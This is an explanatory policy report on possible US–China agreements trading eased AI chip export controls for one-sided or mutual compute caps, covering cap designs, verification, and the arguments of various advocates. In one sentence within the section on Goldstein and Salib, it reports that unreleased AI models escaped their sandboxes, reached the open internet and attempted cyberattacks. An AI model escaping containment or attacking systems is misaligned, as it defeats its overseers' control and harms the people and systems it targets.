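# One-Sided or Mutual Compute Caps in a US–China Deal on AI Chips

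## What would the United States and China be trading?

A chips-for-caps deal is a proposed agreement between the United States and China over computing power for artificial intelligence. The United States restricts which advanced AI chips companies may sell to Chinese buyers. Under the deal, it would ease those restrictions, and in return China would accept a cap on its AI computing power and allow checks that it stays under the cap. Some versions limit only China, while in others the United States also limits itself, and much of the debate is about that difference. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced either kind of deal.

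### What AI chips do

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training it means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model's answers are good, and running it means using them to respond to each user's request. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. "Compute" means the computing power that AI chips supply. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP.

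The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision developers often use for training. At that rate, a single H200 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand of them could finish in about twelve days if they never paused, but in practice they would need several weeks because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

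The number of chips matters as well as their quality, because a developer with weaker chips can compensate by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and engineering work. Comparisons between countries therefore use the compute stock, which is the total performance of all the AI chips a country or its firms can use. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that the American stock is about ten times the Chinese one, with a range of nine to twelve times. They argue that this lead brings more research at home, more customers for American AI products, and more influence for the US government over how the world develops and uses AI.

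The ten-to-one figure is less certain than it sounds because analysts have to guess at smuggling, how long chips last, and how many China makes for itself. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce 200,000 of them, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. A fourfold disagreement about a main input could change the ratio substantially, and it is one reason why a promise from Beijing to stay under a cap would be of little use to Washington without a way to count the chips.

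### How Washington controls the chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, shipments onward from a third country, and transfers inside a foreign country. A firm that wants to sell a controlled chip to a controlled buyer must apply for a licence. Officials may review the application under a "presumption of denial", which means they start by assuming they will refuse it, or under "case-by-case review", which means they look at the particular sale and may approve it.

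Export controls cover chips based on their performance, measured mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Officials can set a TPP threshold to separate the chips they will consider selling from the ones they won't.

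Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the buyer. The Bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties that the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. In September 2025 it extended the list's requirements to any company at least half owned by listed parties, a change that International Trade Insights (2025) calls the Affiliates Rule. In guidance from May 31, 2026, the Bureau told exporters that they need a licence to ship advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

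American aims have shifted. Before 2022, Phillips-Robins and Tan write, Washington generally tried to stay a generation or two ahead of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for advanced chips going anywhere in China, and it widened the rules a year later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Donald Trump has partly returned to the earlier approach. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which its newer Blackwell generation had already surpassed.

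The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. It moved exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To qualify, the exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders and that the chips are not for military use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any users in China and several other countries who will rent the chips over the internet.

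For each chip model, Chinese customers may also receive no more than half the processing power that American customers have received since the model went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send China 500,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that this limit could allow as many as two million sales, and they think it is too generous. In practice, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Few chips have reached China, partly because Beijing has been reluctant to let them in.

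Still, those licences give an idea of what American permission is worth. They allow ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in total, and an H200 has about a third more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip that Phillips-Robins and Tan compare it with. If the companies bought them all, they would get more compute than Huawei could have made in all of 2025, even by SemiAnalysis's higher estimate.

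### Chip relief for a compute cap

The United States would offer chip relief, meaning any easing of these controls for Chinese buyers. This could be a higher performance limit, a larger share of sales, the removal of particular companies from the Entity List, or looser rules on remote access, which means renting chips in another country's data center over the internet.

China would offer a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on either its compute stock or the FLOP that may go into training any one model. The cap would come with verification, the means by which one party checks that the other keeps its limits. It would have to cover more than American chips. Export controls can slow Huawei down by keeping foreign chipmaking equipment out of China, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from filling a data center with the chips Huawei does make. A cap on China's whole compute stock could stop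 that. Beijing would be giving up something Washington cannot take away, which is a large part of why the Americans might want the deal and why the Chinese might ask for a lot in return.

Chip deliveries are also harder to reverse than a cap, because a government can abandon a cap but delivered chips keep working for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models in part on Nvidia chips that had entered China before the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. Anyone drafting a deal would therefore have to consider carefully how many chips to deliver before the first inspection and how many after.

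The United States has already traded relief from an export control once. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology products need, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. China did not promise anything about AI as part of this exchange.

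The existing limit on H200 sales resembles a compute cap but isn't one, because it governs only how many American chips of one model go to China, regardless of what China builds at home, and Washington can change it at any time. A stricter plan from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, isn't a compute cap either. He wants Washington to approve chip exports only while American data centers have at least ten times the compute of Chinese ones. Under either arrangement, Beijing would sign nothing and would have no duty to disclose how much compute it has.

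A one-sided cap would limit only China's compute. Suppose American firms hold 100 units of compute and Chinese firms hold 10. China agrees not to exceed 30 units, and the United States licenses enough chips for it to reach that level, while American firms keep building. If American firms reach 300 units a few years later, they again have ten times as much compute as Chinese firms. China then has three times the compute it started with but cannot narrow the gap without breaking the agreement.

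Under a mutual cap, Beijing might accept the same limit of 30, but the United States would also accept a limit, say 150. American companies would at some point have to stop adding chips, and Washington would need the legal power to make them stop. China would still have only a fifth of the American total. A mutual cap binds both countries without necessarily treating them as equals, though the two governments could also agree to the same limit. Chinese negotiators will focus on the 300 in the one-sided version, and American senators on the 150 in the mutual one.

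### Where things stand in December 2026

Through 2026 the US and Chinese governments discussed the risks of AI and argued over chips, but mostly kept the two subjects separate. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) and Tsinghua University CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They signed nothing on AI, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. The summit also produced a joint Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* reports that it appears to deal with "non-sensitive goods", leaving out advanced chips, AI and export controls.

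The first AI talks under this Trump administration did not begin until September; the Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met on September 20 with AI on the agenda, according to CNA's *Top US, Chinese economic officials meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They set the dialogue's next exchange for November.

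Both items appear in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results published by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The list also includes tariff cuts and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but nothing on chips or compute limits. The White House's own version does not define an "incident", as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to that version, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though Xinhua's English list still uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was not talking about compute caps,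 but a cap that put foreign inspectors in American data centers would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Washington then moved the other way on chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to stop Chinese companies from getting access to advanced American chips through data centers in third countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Trump left for Asia the same day (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). He met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year.

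Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not act on its own in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. That agreement may matter a good deal, but it would not limit how many chips either country could buy or build. Bessent gave no specifics on trade. He said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, after Trump took a "very firm line". The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), while China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule.

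None of the reported results of the three meetings involved trading chips for a cap on compute. The two governments could have discussed such a trade without announcing it. But the administration tightened the controls three days before the leaders met, and it would have had little reason to do so if it was about to offer chip relief, unless it wanted more to bargain with. No official has described the November rule as a bargaining tool.

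Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends the same day, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), so at least one chip-related control will be up for bargaining even if neither side raises compute.

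## What forms could a compute cap take, and whom would each one bind?

A compute cap could take at least six forms. Negotiators could cap China alone, set one ceiling for both countries, fix a ratio between them, freeze both at current levels, cut both by the same percentage, or limit the size of any single training run instead of total stocks. A cap's wording does not reliably show whom it would constrain.

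Suppose American firms hold 70 units of compute and Chinese firms hold 10. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the real gap is probably wider. The table shows the stock each country would hold once it reached its limit.

| Design | Rule in the example | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided cap | China may hold up to 20 | 70, free to grow | 20 | 3.5:1 |
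| Equal ceiling | Neither may hold more than 50 | 50 | 50 | 1:1 |
| Ratio cap | The United States may hold 100 and China 20 | 100 | 20 | 5:1 |
| Freeze | Neither may add compute | 70 | 10 | 7:1 |
| Equal percentage cuts | Each gives up 20% | 56 | 8 | 7:1 |
| Training-run threshold | Neither may train a model above the same FLOP limit | 70, free to grow | 10, free to grow | 7:1 at first |

### How the numbers move

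Under the one-sided cap, Washington would license enough chips for China to reach 20 units, and the American lead would fall from 7:1 to 3.5:1. The lead would then grow again as American firms kept building, and once they had 280 units it would be 14:1, twice what it was when China signed. Because the cap would count both American and Chinese chips, every unit China imported would also leave one less for Huawei to supply, which is a problem for a government that wants its own chip industry to grow.

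An equal ceiling of 50 units would force American companies to switch off or sell 20, more than a quarter of what they own. China could grow fivefold, but only if it could get the chips. If its own factories added 4 units a year and the United States sold it none, China would need ten years to reach the ceiling, and until then the cap would restrain only American companies. A ceiling of 200 would not require either country to cut at first, though American companies would probably reach it long before Chinese ones.

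A ratio cap can take two forms. The table uses fixed numbers, 100 and 20, as the naval powers did when they limited their battleships in 1922, so both countries would eventually have to stop building. The text could instead let China hold a fifth of whatever the United States holds. American companies could then build indefinitely, and China's allowance would rise along with American holdings, but only China would ever have to stop. That cap would be one-sided even though the text named both countries.

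A freeze lets both countries keep the chips they have but stops them from adding more, so the country that would have grown faster loses more. If the United States would otherwise grow from 70 units to 140 in two years, and China from 10 to 15, a freeze would deny American firms 70 units and Chinese firms 5. The American lead would stay at 7:1 instead of widening to about 9:1. There is some reason to expect this pattern. Feith (2026), a witness before the Senate Banking Committee, put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best and warned that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. But if Washington were about to let a million H200s into China, the freeze might hurt China more.

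A freeze would also need a rule about worn-out chips, since AI chips last only a few years. If companies could replace each one with a new chip, total American computing power would grow with every new Nvidia generation. The limit would have to apply to total performance rather than the number of chips.

If American firms hold 70 units of compute and Chinese firms hold 10, equal cuts of 20% leave 56 and 8. The ratio stays at 7 to 1, although American firms give up 14 units and Chinese firms only 2, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 units to 48. A smaller stock has less slack, however, so this could still be a bad deal for China if 10 units were just enough to train a leading model while also serving customers and 8 were not.

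### Equal wording and equal effect

An agreement is formally equal if it sets the same rule for both sides, and effectively equal if both sides give up about as much. The ceiling of 50 is formally equal but very one-sided in effect, because it would require one country to dismantle working data centers while leaving the other room to grow.

Unequal caps can also cut both countries' expected compute by the same proportion. Suppose the United States was heading for 200 units and China for 40, and they agree to caps of 100 and 20. The American cap is five times the Chinese one, but each country gives up half of what it expected to have.

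Even a cap that names only China might barely limit its compute at first. If China's own factories would have brought its stock to only 15 units, a cap of 20 takes nothing away, and the chips that come with the deal leave China better off. The cap reduces China's compute only once its factories could have pushed the stock past 20. Signing a rule that applies to nobody else, though, hurts China politically from the start.

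All of these judgments depend on a forecast of what each country would have built without the deal. Both governments would have an incentive to forecast rapid growth in their own output, since that would make their concessions look bigger. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ fourfold, which gives Chinese negotiators plenty of room to choose a high forecast.

### Why a training-run threshold binds differently

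A stock cap limits how much computing a country can do in a day, while a training-run threshold limits the size of any single job but not the number of jobs.

In the example, suppose the threshold allows a run that would occupy China's entire stock for 70 days and the American stock for 10. Both countries could train a model of the maximum size, but in the time China needed for one, American firms could train seven, or train one and spend the other 60 days running models for paying customers. If the American stock then grew to 700 units, which the rule would allow, American firms could train 70 such models in the same 70 days.

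Large stocks of compute also make a threshold easier to get around. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to do it: fine-tuning an existing model, splitting a run across reporting boundaries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Someone with a lot of spare compute can do more of all three.

A stock cap has the opposite gap, because it does not stop a country from training a very large model slowly. With 10 units, China could match an American run by spending seven times as long on it. A government worried about the balance of power will therefore care mostly about capping stocks, while one worried about what a single very capable model might do will care more about capping runs.

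Whom a compute threshold binds depends on how high it is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. A threshold of 10²⁷ would bind only companies with enormous amounts of compute, most of them presumably American. A threshold of 10²⁴ would also bind Chinese developers, since DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. A lower threshold is therefore more mutual in effect, although the rule applies to both countries on paper at any level.

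The two proposals that set their cap at 10²⁷ FLOP also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the combined speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H200s. At the higher limit, a developer would need almost four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give inspectors some time to notice.

Thresholds also become outdated in two ways. The compute that developers use to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a limit that binds nobody today could bind the leading companies within a couple of years. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, then after three years a training run of fixed size will produce a model that once took 27 times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering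 the threshold to cover the same dangerous abilities. Each reduction would let smaller clusters break the limit, and small clusters are harder to find. Better algorithms would weaken a stock cap too, because China could do more with its 20 units every year.

### A draft treaty with one threshold for both

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full agreement that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Their main aim is to stop everyone from building it, and the balance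 between the two countries is secondary.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. Because companies could otherwise keep improving those older models, the draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Developers would need permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but could train below that range without restriction. They would report each planned run in advance, with their code, data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data center, would have to approve it in writing. Either could refuse, so a Chinese official could block an American company's training run, and vice versa.

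Scher and colleagues based these numbers partly on what someone could do in secret. They would require owners to keep any cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip with about the same processing power as the H200, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.) Someone cheating with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 could pass 10²⁴ in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch large clusters continuously.

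The draft does not cap either country's stock of chips. Existing chips would stay in use, mostly to run existing models, so the American advantage of 70 to 10 would remain on the first day, though it might shrink later. Chip sales between member countries would carry a presumption of approval, so China would get most of the chip relief it could ask for simply by joining. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a chip wears out in a few years while a factory can go on producing. The two governments could also limit the world's yearly output of AI chips. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. This would solve the problem of a country keeping its chips after abandoning the promise it made to get them, but it is very uncertain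 whether a departing country would comply.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies lead partly because they can afford larger training runs, which the ban would prohibit for everyone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They accept losing the lead because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. An administration that doesn't share that fear would see the loss and very little of the benefit.

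They also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which is probably the most controversial part of the draft. They argue that without research limits, the threefold yearly saving would force governments to monitor ever smaller clusters until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

An appendix sketches how the two countries might get there in six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

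1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Both countries start tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication, notify each other of large training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports that include the location and capacity of data centers.
3. The governments negotiate the training ban and test ways of verifying it.
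4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the pause to work on safety and on the social effects of superintelligence.
6. The world builds superintelligence under the safeguards that this work produced.

No binding limit on training applies until the fourth stage. Trump and Xi's incident channel of September 2026 looks a little like the secure lines of communication, but the published results of their meetings include no exchange of data-center figures. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the full agreement did not exist.

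### Tying chip sales to a ratio

Several American proposals would use a compute ratio without an agreement with China. Moolenaar set out his ten-to-one rule as a "compute aggregation trigger" in an August 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials would count the chips China makes and imports, and base licensing decisions on the total. Moolenaar also wanted the chips sold to China to be only slightly better than the best it could mass-produce.

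In April 2026 Moolenaar proposed a stricter cap than before in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. Officials would presume denial of any licence that would take the AI hardware of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, among others, above 5% of the American total. They would count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but on the American side they would count only chips inside the United States. They would also refuse any chip more than 10% better than the best one an adversary makes in volume. Volume means enough to meet a quarter of the adversaries' demand, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026). If no Chinese chip were made in that volume, officials would refuse every chip.

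In the example, China's 10 units are already 14% of the American 70. If China stayed at 10, the United States would need 200 units for that figure to fall to 5%. If the real US–China ratio is between 9:1 and 12:1, China's total is already 8% to 11% of the American total, so the SCALE Act would begin as something close to a ban.

Phillips-Robins and Tan want a rule that would allow some sales. They suggest a target of perhaps 8:1 or 9:1, a bit below the present 10:1. Moving to 8:1 would let China have a quarter more compute than it has now, and its allowance would grow whenever the American stock did. They object to Moolenaar's idea of a single yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies. The agencies don't usually count commercial hardware, and one bad estimate could block or approve a year of orders for chips that last several years. Since some error is certain, they say, officials should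 decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. A government worried about Chinese progress should pick a more conservative ratio than one worried about lost sales.

The existing two-to-one limit on H200 sales is also a ratio, but of shipments rather than stocks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, estimates that it would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. That is less than half the two million that Phillips-Robins and Tan think possible, but about twice what Chinese factories should produce in 2026. If American firms in the example bought 60 more units of an eligible chip and Chinese firms bought 30, the stocks would be 130 and 40, or 3.25:1. In practice the ratio would fall more slowly, because the newest chips add only to the American stock. But a two-to-one rule on sales would move the stocks toward two to one if it covered enough kinds of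 chip for long enough.

None of these proposals would restrict Huawei's output, and the present sales limit does not either. Those based on China's total stock of compute would also give Beijing a reason to be vague about how much it has, since a lower American estimate would allow more chip sales to China.

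## What do supporters of each kind of cap argue?

Supporters of different caps mostly disagree about what would get Beijing to accept a limit and whose AI is dangerous. Few of them write about compute caps by name. Their views on caps follow from what they write about safety talks or "pacing", which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Several would also refuse to give China more chips in return for anything, so the chips-for-caps deal has few open advocates.

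### Pressure first

Shortly before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire urged the Trump administration, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, to close every gap in the export controls, talk to Beijing only about safety, and leave any agreement for later. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, ran policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

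He accepts that the two countries share some interests, since a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten both. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry far more about falling further behind. He estimates that they trail by about eight months and thinks they expect to catch up. As long as they expect that, he argues, they will refuse any limit that would stop them, or sign it and cheat. He concludes that Washington has to make catching up look out of reach.

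McGuire thinks tighter controls could stretch the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, because Chinese developers still depend on American computing power. He estimates China's own production in 2026 at about 2% of the compute of American firms. China's stock is closer to a tenth of America's, presumably in part because Chinese companies have bought or smuggled chips. They can also rent American chips abroad and make their own with American equipment. McGuire would close all of these routes. The Commerce Department's November rule on data centers in third countries is an attempt to close one of them.

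The plan relies on the "scaling laws", the observed pattern that a model improves predictably as its developer uses more compute on it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, McGuire recalled that Biden officials were already betting in 2021 and 2022 that this pattern would hold. If it does, a government that controls the supply of chips controls much of the pace of AI development.

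McGuire expects that if China feared American AI, it would consider "even modest constraints" on that AI worth negotiating for. He also expects that China would keep its side of the deal, because superior American AI would help Washington catch any cheating. The cap would be mutual but lopsided, and the United States would offer restraint instead of chips in exchange. He compares selling AI chips to China with helping a rival's nuclear weapons programme, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever did.

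His evidence that Beijing is not ready to bargain comes mostly from arms control. He writes that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions helped bring about the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports a similar view. When a columnist in Beijing brought up US–Soviet nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

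This evidence poses a problem for McGuire's own plan. If Chinese strategists learned from the Soviet Union never to make concessions from a weak position, a wider gap would make them feel weaker and make a concession look more like the Soviet mistake. McGuire answers that fear can outweigh that lesson. American and Soviet negotiators made no progress until the Cuban Missile Crisis, but nine months later they had signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban.

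The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States in 1963, so the example does show a weaker power signing. But neither agreement limited how many weapons anyone could have. The first limits on missile numbers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. A compute cap also limits numbers, so the 1972 agreement is the closer comparison. It suggests that Beijing might not accept a cap until it had nearly caught up with the United States in compute.

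McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", the only military field in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI. The two governments agreed in 2024 that a human would always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Bessent reported from Shenzhen that they had reached a broader understanding on military AI, but so far this is one official's description of a conversation. If they put it in writing, it will count against McGuire's view of how little China will accept.

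Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, contends that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues the opposite in detail. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic concedes that Chinese developers have found cleverer methods, but argues that finding them takes experiments, which require compute. The paper also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

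Schiffer and Anthropic may not be fully addressing each other's arguments. A country with a fiftieth of its rival's chip output can be only eight months behind, because copying takes fewer resources than going first. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by distilling American models. Chip controls don't directly prevent distillation, so a policy that tightened them and ignored distillation might not produce the lead McGuire wants.

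A very wide American lead could also frighten Beijing into threatening war instead of accepting modest terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an invented scenario in which the American lead is close to the one McGuire hopes for. An American company has built a system that can do nearly all the work people do remotely, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to improve AI far beyond human ability, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments sign a mostly one-directional agreement under which China checks that American development is slowing down. China has little compute to monitor, so the inspectors spend most of their time in the United States.

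McGuire expects the gap to lead to light limits on the United States, but in this scenario it leads to a cap on almost no one else. McGuire also thinks China would have little leverage in such a negotiation. That seems right about chips, but China's nuclear weapons would still give it leverage.

### A mutual deal, with a threat behind it

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, also want Washington to use pressure, but to reach a different settlement. They wrote *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. By then, unreleased models had escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies run them, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

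Supporters of a mutual cap argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say Washington should be prepared to threaten what they call "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

The word "permanently" is important. China is already in second place and tolerates this because its companies hope to overtake the American ones. A one-sided cap of 20 units, with American firms free to grow, would remove that hope, and so would a permanent 5:1 ratio cap. A 5:1 ratio that narrowed over ten years might not. Their premise therefore rules out the simplest kind of China-only cap, but it rules out fewer deals than it seems to.

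The meaning of "throttling" is less clear. In the article's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, "trade" could be a verb, meaning that Washington would give up throttling in exchange for pacing, or "trade throttling" could be a noun, meaning a squeeze on China's trade. On either reading, throttling is pressure that Washington can apply or withhold, and China avoids it through a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious target, since export controls already slow Chinese developers and American officials can tighten or loosen them on their own. The word could also cover wider trade restrictions.

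If throttling means chip controls, ending it would be chip relief, and Goldstein and Salib would be closer than anyone else here to supporting a trade of chips for a mutual cap. They would also have a practical problem, because a threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing, and McGuire's campaign would impose it whatever China did. Each time Washington tightens the controls for its own reasons, as it did three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it has less left to threaten. Once it has nothing left to threaten, it can only offer to loosen the controls.

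Goldstein and Salib used to put more weight on inviting China to cooperate. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, they called collaboration the rational American response (*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, 2025). A month later they proposed that both countries back a single leading laboratory (*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, 2025). In their 2026 article they still want cooperation, but they think Washington would need a threat to get it.

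Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks a mutual deal can work even if, as people who distrust Beijing worry, one side may not keep its word. In *The U.S. and China Will Never Trust Each Other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. She wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, neither of which would depend on trust. By her test, a one-sided cap would give China no reason to hold back except whatever Washington offered in return, because China would have no assurance about American AI.

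In *alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler draws a stricter conclusion from Chinese pride. The post's "tentative thesis" is that neither country will accept a subordinate position in AI, so the likely outcomes are a continuing race or a deal that sets the same cap for both. This is a guess, with no evidence from negotiations to support it. If it is right, every unequal cap fails, including a ratio cap that the Americans might regard as generous.

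### Talks without a trade

McGuire bases part of his case on the only official US–China dialogue on AI under Biden, held in Geneva in 2024. He writes that the American government sent technical experts to set out the risks the two countries most shared, while the Chinese government sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He takes this as proof that Beijing regards safety talks as a way to get chips.

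Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tells the same story but draws a milder conclusion. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the two sides had expected different conversations, and that by 2026 they could have the same one. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) partly blame who attended, and want each government to send senior officials together with real technical experts.

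All of these accounts are American, and McGuire worked on the policy himself. A Chinese diplomat might answer that he had raised the subject his government cared about most. That is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to trade chips for a cap, because it means Beijing has already said what it wants.

Singer opposes that exchange. He thinks Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which China would get looser chip controls for promising stronger safety measures, as it did in 2024. He calls a grand bargain that would broadly relax the competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He offers little argument for these views, but the first is easy to defend. China would keep the chips, while "stronger safety measures" could mean almost anything, and a company could adopt them on paper without following them.

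A compute cap sets a number, and inspectors can in principle count chips, but there is no agreed way to measure safety. The case against trading chips for vague safety promises therefore doesn't fully apply to trading them for caps. Singer's rejection of a grand bargain probably does apply, at least to a deal large enough to change the balance between the two countries.

Singer instead wants a conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He compares this to crash tests for cars, but notes that a model changes after its release as developers update it and users discover new things it can do. He suggests that American and Chinese experts could compare how they organise "red teams", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts that draw out sensitive information or the specialised biological knowledge that developers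 feed into models. American companies would advise the government because they know the products best, though he adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind.

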